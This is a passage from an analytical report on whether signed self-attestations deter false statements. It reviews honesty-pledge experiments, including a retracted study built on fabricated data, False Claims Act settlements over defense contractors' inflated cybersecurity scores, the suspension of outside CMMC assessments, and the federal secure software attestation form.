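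Moving a signature box seemed to cost almost nothing, and governments took up the idea. *Honesty Declarations*, a report from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, cited an early version of the paper and concluded that a declaration at the start of the tax return could make people reconsider what they declare.

### Replication and retraction

The effect of signing first disappeared in larger samples. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. The 2012 paper's five authors were all co-authors. The sixth study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect one seventh as large as the original. People who signed first were as likely to cheat as those who signed last, cheated by as much and claimed similar expenses. In the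 comparison group, 56% overstated their scores, so there was ample room for a reduction in cheating.

Kristal and colleagues also published the original insurance data and pointed out that, before the experiment began, the cars of customers who would later sign at the bottom had about 15,000 more miles on the odometer than the other group's cars. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal, so the researchers suggested that the randomization might have failed.

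A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a worse problem, which they described in August 2021 on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. The mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, so that as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. For the first car on each policy, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none had driven more. People tend to round large numbers when they write them down, but round numbers were no more common than others in the new readings. Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in a different font, and appeared to be copies of other customers' readings with up to 1,000 miles added. The researchers concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but they could not tell from the file who had done it.

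The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021, in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*. The blog post *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) presented evidence that someone had also tampered with the first laboratory study. Several rows of its spreadsheet were out of order, and traces in the file indicated that someone had moved most of them by hand from one experimental group to another. The suspicious rows showed an especially large effect in the predicted direction.

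These failures concern the position of the signature. Kristal and colleagues state explicitly that they make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing, but one of their six studies included people who signed nothing. Participants were asked to roll a 12-sided die twice and report the total, with higher totals earning more raffle tickets. The average reported total was above 13, the average expected from honest reporting, and was similar whether or not people had signed.

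### Pledging compared with not pledging

The largest test of honesty pledges had more encouraging results. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game for real money in which players could evade tax. Before playing, each person took either one of the 21 oaths or none.

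Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the rest had no significant effect. If none of the oaths worked, a test at the 5% significance level would produce about one false positive, so chance is unlikely to explain ten positive results. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion, which implies that players without an oath evaded a little under a fifth of the time. Experts predicted the most effective oaths more accurately than laypeople did, but both groups largely failed. An agency drafting an attestation therefore has little reason to trust its own judgment about which wording will make people honest, and would have to test several versions.

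Other experiments find smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined several studies and found that an oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth, so if half of a group would cheat without an oath, about 44% would cheat with one. In one of the studies, the oath increased dishonesty.

How people agree to a statement may matter as much as its wording. Advanced Hindsight's *Honesty*, a case study of laboratory tests meant to inform HMRC, describes two studies, with 6,816 people in total, that compared ways of agreeing to an honesty statement. Typing one's name or retyping the whole statement significantly reduced the share of cheaters in both studies. The case study reports no such consistent reduction for ticking a box or signing. It also found that cheating fell as people received more prompts, up to nine over three days.

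Two experiments are a little closer to business settings. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, players could lie in messages they sent to other players. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% among those offered a truth-telling oath to sign, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a lenient one-sided test. Selfish lies, which hurt the recipient, fell by more than half with the oath, while lies that benefited both players fell much less. Some false attestations resemble the lies that benefited both players. A false form may suit both a supplier who wants to make the sale and an official who wants to finish buying the software, while putting the agency's systems at risk.

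*Collective Honesty?* (2021) tested whether a signature still works when people decide together. In the experiment, 127 students at the University of Kiel did the same kind of number puzzle, either alone or in pairs. Some signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of the form, and the others had no declaration on theirs. Among those working alone, 2 of 20 signers overstated their scores, compared with 9 of 23 non-signers. Among the pairs, 1 of 21 that signed overstated their scores, compared with 7 of 21 that did not sign. These differences are large but depend on very few people. If one more individual signer had overstated their score, the p-value for individuals would have risen from 0.039 to about 0.10. If one more signing pair had done so, the p-value for pairs would have risen from 0.045 to about 0.13.

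### Declarations on real tax forms

Honesty declarations have been less effective outside the laboratory. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, ran a trial on Guatemala's tax website with 627,242 taxpayers, who filed 3.2 million returns. Every taxpayer had to complete a CAPTCHA before reaching the return, and the website randomly added one of six messages to this step, or none. One message asked taxpayers to type their name under a promise to fill out the form honestly. This message had no effect on the average tax declared.

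The sample was so large that chance is unlikely to explain the failure. But the other five messages failed too, including one stating how many taxpayers had recently faced legal proceedings. Kettle and colleagues think the setting may have been the problem, since people trying to get past a pop-up may not read it closely. Kristal and colleagues add that the return already had a signature box at the end, so the trial tested the effect of a second signature.

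They also describe two other field trials. A British local authority compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom and found no significant difference. In the United States, vendors reporting their sales to the government declared a higher median amount when the form began with a signature prompt than when it had none. The vendor trial is the most relevant to companies, but the published account gives no further statistics, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

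HMRC tried an honesty declaration on the online return for value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that British businesses collect and report themselves. Before entering any figures, users had to tick a box confirming that they had checked their calculations. Williams and Crossfield (2021), in *Upfront Honesty Declaration*, interviewed 20 business users and tracked their eye movements as they used the form. Most skipped the declaration until they found they could not continue without ticking the box.

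The prompt seemed to affect people more by interrupting them than through its wording. Owners of small and mid-sized businesses, who often left the details to an accountant, were the most affected. Some thought they had made a mistake and said they would stop and recheck the figures or call the accountant. Finance professionals in larger companies felt the least affected. Several colleagues had already checked their figures, and they believed a dishonest return could end their careers without benefiting them personally. They told the interviewers the prompt came too late, because they had decided what to report before opening the form.

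Twenty interviews cannot show how many people behave this way, and few people would tell a tax authority's researchers that they cheat. The confusion that prompted the extra checks would probably also fade once users got used to the box.

### From volunteers to corporate officers

Most volunteers in these experiments answered for themselves, about something they had just done, with a few dollars at stake. A corporate officer signs on behalf of thousands of people, often with advice from lawyers, and attests to facts that other people have reported.

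To extend the earlier arithmetic, let N be the amount of money a signer would give up to avoid signing a falsehood. A company run by its owner then cheats when C is greater than p'(V + S) + N. In the invented example, cheating saved the company $1 million and carried an expected penalty of $0.75 million, so N would have to be at least $250,000 to stop the owner. In Kristal and colleagues' repeat of the puzzle experiment, nobody could earn more than $42. Experiments on this scale can show that N is a few dollars for some people, but they provide little evidence about whether it reaches $250,000 for anyone.

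Salaried officers may be easier to influence than owners, because most of the savings from cheating go to someone else. If the company saves $1 million and the officer's bonus rises by $5,000, a modest reluctance to lie could make the officer refuse, though the company may then find a more willing signer.

An officer's conscience also does little good if the officer doesn't know the statement is false. The volunteers in the experiments knew how many puzzles they had solved, but a chief executive may sincerely attest that the company scans its software for vulnerabilities when an engineering team stopped doing so months ago. In that case, signing helps only if it makes the executive ask. The small-business owners in the VAT interviews said they would go back and check, but the professionals in larger companies already had checking procedures and saw no reason to repeat them. The experiments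 may apply better to sub-certifications, where the engineering manager who signs knows whether the scans took place.

Legal advice can also let officers sign without feeling dishonest, in which case a pledge of honesty has little effect. A volunteer who solved seven puzzles cannot honestly report ten, but if a form asks whether a company "regularly" tests its software, a lawyer may be able to find a meaning of "regularly" that fits whatever the company does.

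Timing also limits the comparison. Players in Zickfeld and colleagues' experiment took their oaths before deciding whether to evade tax, but many corporate attestations describe what a company has already done. If a company hasn't tested its software by the time an officer signs, the officer can only decide whether to admit it. The experiments therefore support promises made before the work starts more than certificates signed afterward, though a broken promise is harder to punish than a false certificate.

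## False-statement liability and defense contractors' self-reported security scores

US defense contractors score their own cybersecurity and report the result to the Defense Department. Unlike volunteers in the honesty experiments, who could lie without penalty, a contractor that lies about its cybersecurity may have to pay the government several times what the government lost as a result. In a few cases, an outsider later scored the same company. Those cases show how wrong a self-attestation can be even when the law punishes false statements heavily.

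### What the law requires

The general criminal law against false statements is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which prosecutors used against Nitin Shah for his bid form. They must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly and willfully made a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. They don't have to prove that the government lost money. A statement is material here if it could have influenced an official decision, whether or not it did. Acting willfully means knowing that making the false statement was unlawful. The usual maximum sentence is five years, compared with 20 years for a willfully false certification under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

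The False Claims Act is a civil law that protects government money. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant knowingly submitted, or caused someone else to submit, a claim for payment that was false or relied on a false statement, and that the falsehood was material to payment. A subcontractor can be liable without billing the government, because its charges end up in the main contractor's invoice. Lying to a private customer who pays with its own money does not violate the Act.

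The Act's definition of knowledge covers defendants who knew the truth, deliberately avoided it or recklessly disregarded it, and the plaintiff does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An executive who approves a security score without asking how it was calculated could therefore expose the company to a civil suit without committing a crime under section 1001. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time, so lawyers cannot always defend the company by later finding a reading of the rules that makes its claim true.

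Materiality can be harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Court held that a company can make a false claim by billing for specific services without disclosing that it has broken an important requirement. But if the government paid in full despite knowing about the breach, the payment is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

| | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | False Claims Act |
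|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | Federal prosecutors | The government or a private whistleblower |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| State of mind | Knowing and willful | Knowing, deliberately ignorant or reckless |
| Claim on government money | Not needed | Needed |
| Main penalty | Prison or a fine | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |

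Treble damages raise the penalty in the earlier model. Suppose a contractor saves $200,000 by leaving out security controls, and a court would put the government's loss at $1 million. If the contractor only had to repay the loss, cheating would be profitable as long as the chance of detection was below 20%. Treble damages lower that threshold to about 7%, and the separate penalty for each false invoice lowers it further.

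Whistleblower suits raise the chance of detection. Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the whistleblower against the contractor MORSECORP, describes the process in *Our Successes*. A private person who suspects fraud files a complaint under seal, which keeps it secret while the government investigates. The government may take over the case, and if it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. The whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers.

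### How contractors score themselves

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information, such as technical drawings, must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements on matters such as access control, monitoring and incident response. As Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. Each deduction is one, three or five points, depending on how much damage the gap could do, and a company that met none of the requirements would score -203. The contractor must also have a system security plan, which describes its computer systems and how it protects them. Without one, it cannot calculate a valid score.

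Since late 2020, contractors have had to enter their scores in a Defense Department database. Unlike a form that only lets the signer attest to compliance, the database accepts low scores, and the scoring method sets no universal passing mark. A contractor that truthfully reports a score of -50 also admits that it does not meet requirements in its contract. If the department pays the contractor anyway, the *Escobar* decision makes a later suit over those gaps much harder to win.

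A contractor that truthfully reports a low score therefore gains some legal protection but may lose business. If Harford's model holds here, a heavier penalty for lying would make contractors report their scores more honestly, but it would improve their security only if officials and other customers responded to low scores.

### MORSECORP's score

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required it to meet the NIST standard in full. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists the facts the company admitted in a 2025 settlement.

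From January 2018, the company had not fully implemented the required controls, and some of the gaps could have let an intruder take defense information. It used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met federal security standards. It also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021.

That same month, MORSECORP reported a score of 104, which implies that it had lost only six points. In July 2022, a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its real score was -142. That score implies a loss of 252 points, and because no requirement is worth more than five, MORSECORP must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements.

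MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the government's database. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). The government served a subpoena about the company's security that March. MORSECORP corrected the score in June, 11 months after hearing from the consultant and 29 months after reporting the false figure. It settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million, and Berich received $851,000 of that.

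Nothing in MORSECORP's admissions shows that anyone there knew in January 2021 that the score was wrong. The evidence of knowledge is the consultant's finding in July 2022. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outsider calculated a lower one. The company was therefore penalized for failing to correct a statement, which may be easier to prove than a lie when signing.

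MORSECORP may have improved its security before it corrected its reported score. The period for which it admitted having incomplete controls ended in February 2023, seven months after the consultant's finding and a month before the subpoena. That date could mark only the end of the period the settlement covered. But if it reflects a real improvement, the consultant's examination may have prompted the company to improve its security, while the threat of a penalty for its false statement may have prompted it only to correct the database entry.

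The case could also discourage other contractors from hiring consultants, since a bad score becomes evidence of what the company knew. The Act reduces the incentive to avoid an assessment by also covering deliberate ignorance and recklessness. A plaintiff would still find it easier to prove that a company ignored a written score of -142 than that it was reckless not to commission an assessment.

### Who exposed the other companies

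Nearly all of the best-documented cases began with someone inside the company:

| Company and year of settlement | Amount | Who exposed the problem | Years at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9m | Former senior director of cybersecurity | 2013–2015 |
| MORSECORP (2025) | $4.6m | Head of security | 2018–2023 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | $8.4m | Former director of engineering | 2015–2021 |
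| Illumina (2025) | $9.8m | Former executive | 2016–2023 |
| LOGZONE (2026) | $0.5m | Government assessors | 2021–2025 |
| Honeywell Aerospace (2026) | $2.0m | Former IT employee | 2020–2023 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace (2026) | $13m | Former director of cybersecurity | 2018–2024 |
| Johnson Controls (2026) | $5m | Two whistleblowers | 2018–2025 |

MORSECORP admitted the main facts. Most of the other settlements resolved allegations that no court had tested.

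Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025) reports that the Raytheon case began with a suit by Branson Kenneth Fowler, the company's former director of engineering. Most of the alleged conduct took place before contractors had to report scores. Nightwing, which took over the business involved, joined the settlement even though the conduct predated its ownership. Mayer Brown (2026) concludes that companies buying a contractor should investigate its potential liability under the Act. Liability can therefore lead a buyer to check claims that the government accepted without examination.

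Illumina sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies, allegedly with software vulnerabilities and, according to Hogan Lovells, without systems to find and fix them. GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses* says the company was accused of falsely certifying that it met security standards. Illumina did not report a false NIST score. The whistleblower, former executive Erica Lenore, received $1.9 million.

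Georgia Tech's research arm also settled in 2025, after two former members of the university's cybersecurity team sued. The government's complaint alleged that the university had reported a score for a nonexistent campus-wide network, and that the laboratory doing the defense work had no valid score of its own. A score can therefore mislead because of what it covers, even if its arithmetic is correct.

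The 2026 cases follow a similar pattern. A former Honeywell IT employee sued in 2022 over the company's quantum computing work for the Defense Department. National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities* reports her allegation that Honeywell forced her out for raising security concerns. She called the firewall protecting one of its networks "a smokescreen to hide its inadequate security practices". Honeywell settled without admitting liability, and she received about $376,000.

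ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace paid the largest sum so far. According to the government, consultants told the companies in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that they lacked dozens of controls. These gaps would have resulted in scores of -59 and 21 if the companies had kept the security plans needed to calculate them. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) reports that the whistleblower said he had raised concerns internally and lost his job for it. He received $2.35 million from the settlement, and the companies appear to have paid another $180,000 to resolve his retaliation claim.

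ILC Astrospace allegedly posted no score between November 2020 and October 2024. That should have made it ineligible for the department's contracts, but the government says the company kept submitting claims for payment. If so, withholding an attestation had no immediate consequence because nobody acted on the empty database entry.

The Johnson Controls settlement concerned 25 contracts and subcontracts, mostly for heating, ventilation and other building services. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reports that the company allegedly lacked enough information about its own systems to control access to protected data. Someone signing for such a company might sincerely believe a false statement.

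Arnold & Porter counted 17 settlements by early November 2026 under the Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which began in 2021. Whistleblowers started 11 of the cases, and most of these whistleblowers had some responsibility for security or information technology. This agrees with Dyck, Morse and Zingales's finding that access to information and financial rewards lead people to report fraud. The whistleblowers in the MORSECORP, Illumina, Honeywell and ILC cases each received between 18% and 20% of the settlement.

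Some companies have also reported their own violations. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million after disclosing theirs, and Greenberg Traurig says the Justice Department gave them credit for the disclosure. Such a discount resembles the option to confess in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

These settlements are weaker evidence about self-attestations than they appear. The alleged false claims were mostly invoices, which were false because the contractor had not met the security terms of its contract. ILC Astrospace faced liability without having posted a score, and most of Raytheon's alleged conduct came before the scoring system existed. The government could therefore have sued many of these companies even if they had never signed a score. A signed score does add a specific figure that an employee, a consultant or an assessor can show to be wrong.

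### What happened when the government checked

The Defense Department had reason to distrust contractors' claims before it began collecting scores. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as multi-factor authentication and strong passwords.

The LOGZONE case is the clearest government check of a self-reported score. LOGZONE, a logistics company, had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In 2024, assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees defense contracts, gave it -170. To score that low, the company must have failed at least 56 of the 110 requirements, including many of the most heavily weighted ones.

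Signing for a perfect score had evidently not led anyone at LOGZONE to find these gaps, or else someone had found them and not reported them. The assessment did not get everything fixed at once either. According to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, the alleged failures continued until March 2025.

One such case does not show how many scores are false. The Justice Department does not explain why the assessors chose LOGZONE, and it does not issue a press release when an assessment confirms a company's score. Assessing a random sample of contractors would give a less biased estimate.

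*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey in which self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors questioned their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar results from surveys released that week by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell services to contractors that need to comply, so they benefit from such doubts. Still, a rising average score could reflect either better security or more generous scoring, and the scores alone cannot show which.

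### The move to outside assessment, and its suspension

The Defense Department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify some of the contractor security claims it had been taking on trust. A 2021 revision cut the levels from five to three and allowed more self-assessment. Level 1 covers basic protection of contract information. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of the NIST standard, and Level 3 adds stricter requirements for the most sensitive work.

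MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* describes the planned schedule. Contractors would begin with self-assessments on November 10, 2025. A year later, many of those at Level 2 would need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and the department would apply the full program to contract awards in 2028.

Under the program's rules, a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessment lasts three years, but a senior official of the contractor must affirm every year that the company still complies. The affirmation covers the time between assessments, when a company could let its protections lapse. It also carries a named official's signature, which a score in a database lacks. That official can compare the company's current condition with the last outside assessment.

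The department suspended the outside assessments on July 13, 2026, four months before they were due to become mandatory. It said the program had created prohibitive costs and was driving innovative companies out of defense work. During the suspension, officials may ask only for self-assessments in new contracts and must remove outside-assessment requirements from existing ones, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*.

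The contractual duty to protect information remains, as do the scores and the annual affirmations. The department also says its own assessors will continue to examine selected contractors. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a guide for North Carolina businesses, concludes that enforcement now depends more heavily on the accuracy of self-assessments. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* similarly argues that the suspension may increase contractors' exposure under the False Claims Act. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

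A task force began a 60-day review and asked the industry for comments. By September 9, the department was reviewing more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who would have had to pay for assessments had an obvious reason to support it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, notes that one question in the review was how to make better use of self-attestation.

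Cyber AB, the body that accredits the outside assessors, replied that self-assessment had already failed among defense contractors and that nothing could substitute for third-party verification. Cyber AB also has an interest in the outcome, but the scores of MORSECORP and LOGZONE support its complaint about self-assessment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18.

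The suspension is a rough test of what contractors do when they no longer expect an outside check. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which 78.2% of respondents were either continuing toward certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts. The 78.2% combines two groups that face different choices. If half of all respondents already had certificates, for example, about 44% of the rest would have delayed or slowed their efforts.

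About a fifth of respondents (20.3%) had paused spending on certification, but in each of several other areas of cybersecurity, between 75.4% and 84.4% reported no change in spending. In the short run, companies seem to have cut back on proving their security more than on security itself. The survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments, and took place within months of the announcement, too soon to measure any slower decline. Pressure from customers may also have kept some companies from cutting back. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said their main contractors had paused the certification requirements, and 76.6% had heard nothing from them about the suspension.

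### Whether the liability deters

The argument that liability deters false scores depends heavily on whistleblowers. A contractor can easily hide its security gaps from a government office, but not from the people who run its security. Any of them could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars, or more, by revealing that a score is false. A manager who exaggerates the score has to rely on them to stay silent for years, including those the company later dismisses.

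Whistleblowers can sue even when the government shows little interest. The government declined to join whistleblower Brian Markus's case against Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, but he continued without it. The company failed to get the suit dismissed and settled on the second day of the trial, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Pays $9m Settlement Over Whistleblower Allegations*.

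There have nonetheless been few cases. Ten of Arnold & Porter's 17 settlements were for failing to meet the NIST standard under defense contracts, or about two a year. Tens of thousands of companies handle the Defense Department's sensitive information. If 20,000 of them broke the rules, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a settlement in a given year, which is far below the thresholds in the earlier example.

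Defenders of the Act can reply that settlements understate its effects. Suits stay secret while the government investigates, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, although these covered all kinds of fraud, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*. A company that fixes a problem when its security director complains never shows up in a case, and prompting such fixes may be the Act's most useful effect. There would be few cases whether the law deterred nearly everyone or caught almost no one. The little direct evidence from checks of self-reported scores favors the second explanation, since LOGZONE's and MORSECORP's actual scores were far from the ones they claimed.

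The settlements also look small, but even a modest one could exceed what a contractor saves by skipping controls, if it were certain. Those savings might be a few million dollars for a large contractor and much less for a small one. Markus originally sought at least $2.6 billion, the value of Aerojet's government contracts over three years, and the company paid $9 million, or about 0.3% of that. But a company choosing whether to cheat weighs the penalty against the savings. The contract value is a poor yardstick for deterrence because the government did receive goods and services for its money.

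But companies that settle usually pay less than treble damages. Half of ILC's $13 million settlement was restitution, so it paid about twice the government's estimated loss. Honeywell paid 2.1 times its restitution of $972,628. At double damages, the contractor in the earlier example would still profit from cheating if its chance of detection were below 10%, ignoring legal fees and lost business.

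Delay weakens deterrence further. Honeywell settled about four years after the whistleblower sued, and Raytheon settled in 2025 over conduct that allegedly began in 2015. A manager deciding whether to spend money on security this year may expect to have left the job before anyone asks about it. Longer violations produce more false invoices and so a larger potential liability, but the company pays, not necessarily the manager responsible. Berich also sued MORSECORP's chief executive, but in the announced settlement the company paid. A late penalty also cannot protect information that an intruder took while the department was relying on a false score.

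The scoring system works better against vague claims. A contractor that promises "adequate" security can argue about what the word means, whereas one that reports a score of 104 makes a claim about all 110 requirements. The main uncertainty is which systems the score must cover. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, told Congress at the November hearing that the government often fails to identify which information needs protection. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that such confusion can lead companies to secure far more than necessary. A company could also leave a system out of its score in good faith, or claim afterward that the omission was an honest mistake. Recklessness would be difficult to prove in either case unless the government had marked the documents clearly.

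Some honest companies may choose to leave defense contracting rather than sign. A small manufacturer with no security staff might be unsure whether it meets every requirement, while a less scrupulous competitor reports 110 and takes the contract. Careful companies have some protection because the Act does not punish honest mistakes and the scoring method lets them report gaps. But if customers reject companies with low scores, that protection is weaker, and the scheme may reward the companies most willing to exaggerate.

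The best evidence of companies leaving defense work concerns the cost of certification, not fear of liability for signing a self-assessment. Lyndon Lattie, who heads the five-person company SmartCert, told the November hearing that preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and making the necessary fixes would cost just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee. But some of that money would pay for protections that defense contracts already required of companies handling sensitive information. A company that signed the self-assessment but could not afford those protections was reporting either a low score or a false one.

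## Paper trails and the federal secure software development attestation form

An outsider can recalculate a defense contractor's score. In June 2024, US federal agencies began collecting a looser kind of statement from their software suppliers. An executive signed a form attesting that the company followed certain secure development practices, and by default the company sent no evidence with it. Nobody seems to have measured the form's effects, but its text helps explain what records add to a signed statement.

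### What the producer signed

The form was a response to the SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into several federal agencies. In May 2021, President Biden ordered NIST to define secure development practices. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to make the agencies require them. OMB's director did so in memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young 2022), telling agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to the practices.

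CISA wrote a common form for this purpose and released the final version, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions*, in March 2024. *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations*, which gives staff directions from two Department of Commerce officials, Higgins and Bradley, includes a full copy of the form as an attachment.

The signer attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices. One group requires the company to separate and protect the systems on which it writes and builds its software, monitor access to them, enforce multi-factor authentication, limit risky software, encrypt sensitive data, and watch for attacks. The other three cover managing the security of its own and other people's code, tracking where that code came from, and checking for vulnerabilities before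 each release.

The chief executive must sign the form or designate an employee with authority to bind the company to sign it. The form carries a warning that willfully giving false or misleading information may violate 18 U.S.C. 1001, the statute prosecutors used against Nitin Shah.

The attestation also covers future versions of the software until the company tells agencies that its practices no longer conform. The signer promises to notify agencies if the company "ceases" to follow the practices. Read literally, this promise does not require a company to notify agencies if it discovers that it never followed the practices, which was roughly MORSECORP's position after its consultant's report.

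Some software needed no attestation, including open-source programs that agencies obtained directly and older products without a major update since September 2022. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023), known as M-23-16, also exempted free commercial software such as web browsers. The government was relying on its power as a paying customer, and Young explained that users of free software have no opportunity to negotiate with the producer.

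### When a producer could not sign

A company could avoid signing by hiring an outside assessor. The assessor had to be certified by FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency. The company then ticked a box and attached the assessment.

A company that could not attest to every practice, and had no assessment to attach, could still admit its gaps. It had to list the practices it could not attest to, describe what it was doing about the resulting risks, and submit a plan for fixing them.

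| Route | Signed attestation | Evidence the agency received | Further work for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-attestation | Yes | None by default | None by default |
| Outside assessment | Not needed | The assessment | Keep the assessment from being posted publicly |
| Remediation plan | No | List of gaps, safeguards and a plan | Judge the plan and ask OMB for an extension |

Agencies therefore received detailed documents from companies that admitted problems, but only a single signed form from those that claimed to have none. An agency with limited staff for checking suppliers would have had the least information about any that were lying.

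The outside assessment also replaced the named signatory, whereas the rules for defense contractors require both. When a software producer attached an assessment, no executive was responsible for the assessment's accuracy or for what happened after the assessor left.

Admitting a gap burdened the customer too. Under M-23-16, an agency that accepted a remediation plan had to either send it to OMB with a request for an extension or stop using the software. At Commerce, if a producer offered neither a form nor other documentation, officials had to look for a substitute product. If they found none, they could ask OMB for a waiver, but the purchase stayed on hold until OMB replied.

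A signed form took much less effort. The Commerce official filled in an internal questionnaire and told the contracting officer that the attestation process was complete. Higgins and Bradley's procedure had no step for asking the producer for evidence, although M-22-18 allowed agencies to request it. Both the company selling the software and an official who needed it quickly had good reason to want a signature.

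### What records add to a signature

Records can make someone check the facts before signing, establish what the company claimed, and show later what the signer knew. The form did little to make signers check the facts. None of its fields required a figure from a log, scan or test, so an executive could complete it from memory. A careful executive would collect sub-certifications from the engineering managers, but the company could file the form without them.

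The government estimated that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which suggests that it did not expect much investigation. DHS, CISA's parent department, took the three hours from an estimate for paperwork on contractors' telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The other 20 minutes were for the company's chief information security officer. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2023), an industry group, asked for a more accurate estimate. Three hours might be enough to ask several engineers whether they follow the practices, but probably not to test whether every build system enforces multi-factor authentication.

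Some of the practices leave records. A company that monitors access to its build systems will have access logs, and one that scans every release will have scan results. If investigators found no such records, that would count against the company. But the form did not set a period for keeping them, and signers did not have to identify the ones they had relied on.

The form was better at documenting the claim. It recorded who signed, in what position and on what date. If the attestation covered particular products, the form also listed their names, version numbers and release dates, so a company could not easily argue later that it had meant a different product. The company could much more easily dispute what it had claimed to do, because the form described many of the practices loosely.

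A signature alone is also weak evidence of what the signer knew. The attestation was limited to the signer's knowledge, and the criminal statute punishes only willful falsehood, so a prosecutor would need a document like the consultant's report to MORSECORP. The form did not create such a document, but it could have by asking signers to list the records they had reviewed. An executive who listed a scan report showing 40 unfixed vulnerabilities could hardly claim ignorance of them, and leaving the list blank would be an admission that the executive had not reviewed any records.

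Companies have reason to avoid creating such evidence. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of 12 people from six US agencies, held under a rule against identifying speakers. Participants said that sharing vulnerability information can expose a company to legal liability, citing the SEC's case against SolarWinds as an example. They also said that companies do not produce statements about whether known vulnerabilities affect their products unless told to. If companies choose which records to keep, they may keep few that could be used against them, which is a reason to specify the records in advance.

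### Vague claims and dated ones

The easiest way to tell a loose claim from a precise one is to ask what evidence would disprove it. The last row of this table is invented, and the others come from the form.

| Claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| The company encrypts sensitive data "to the extent practicable and based on risk" | Evidence that it could have encrypted more, and that the risk justified doing so |
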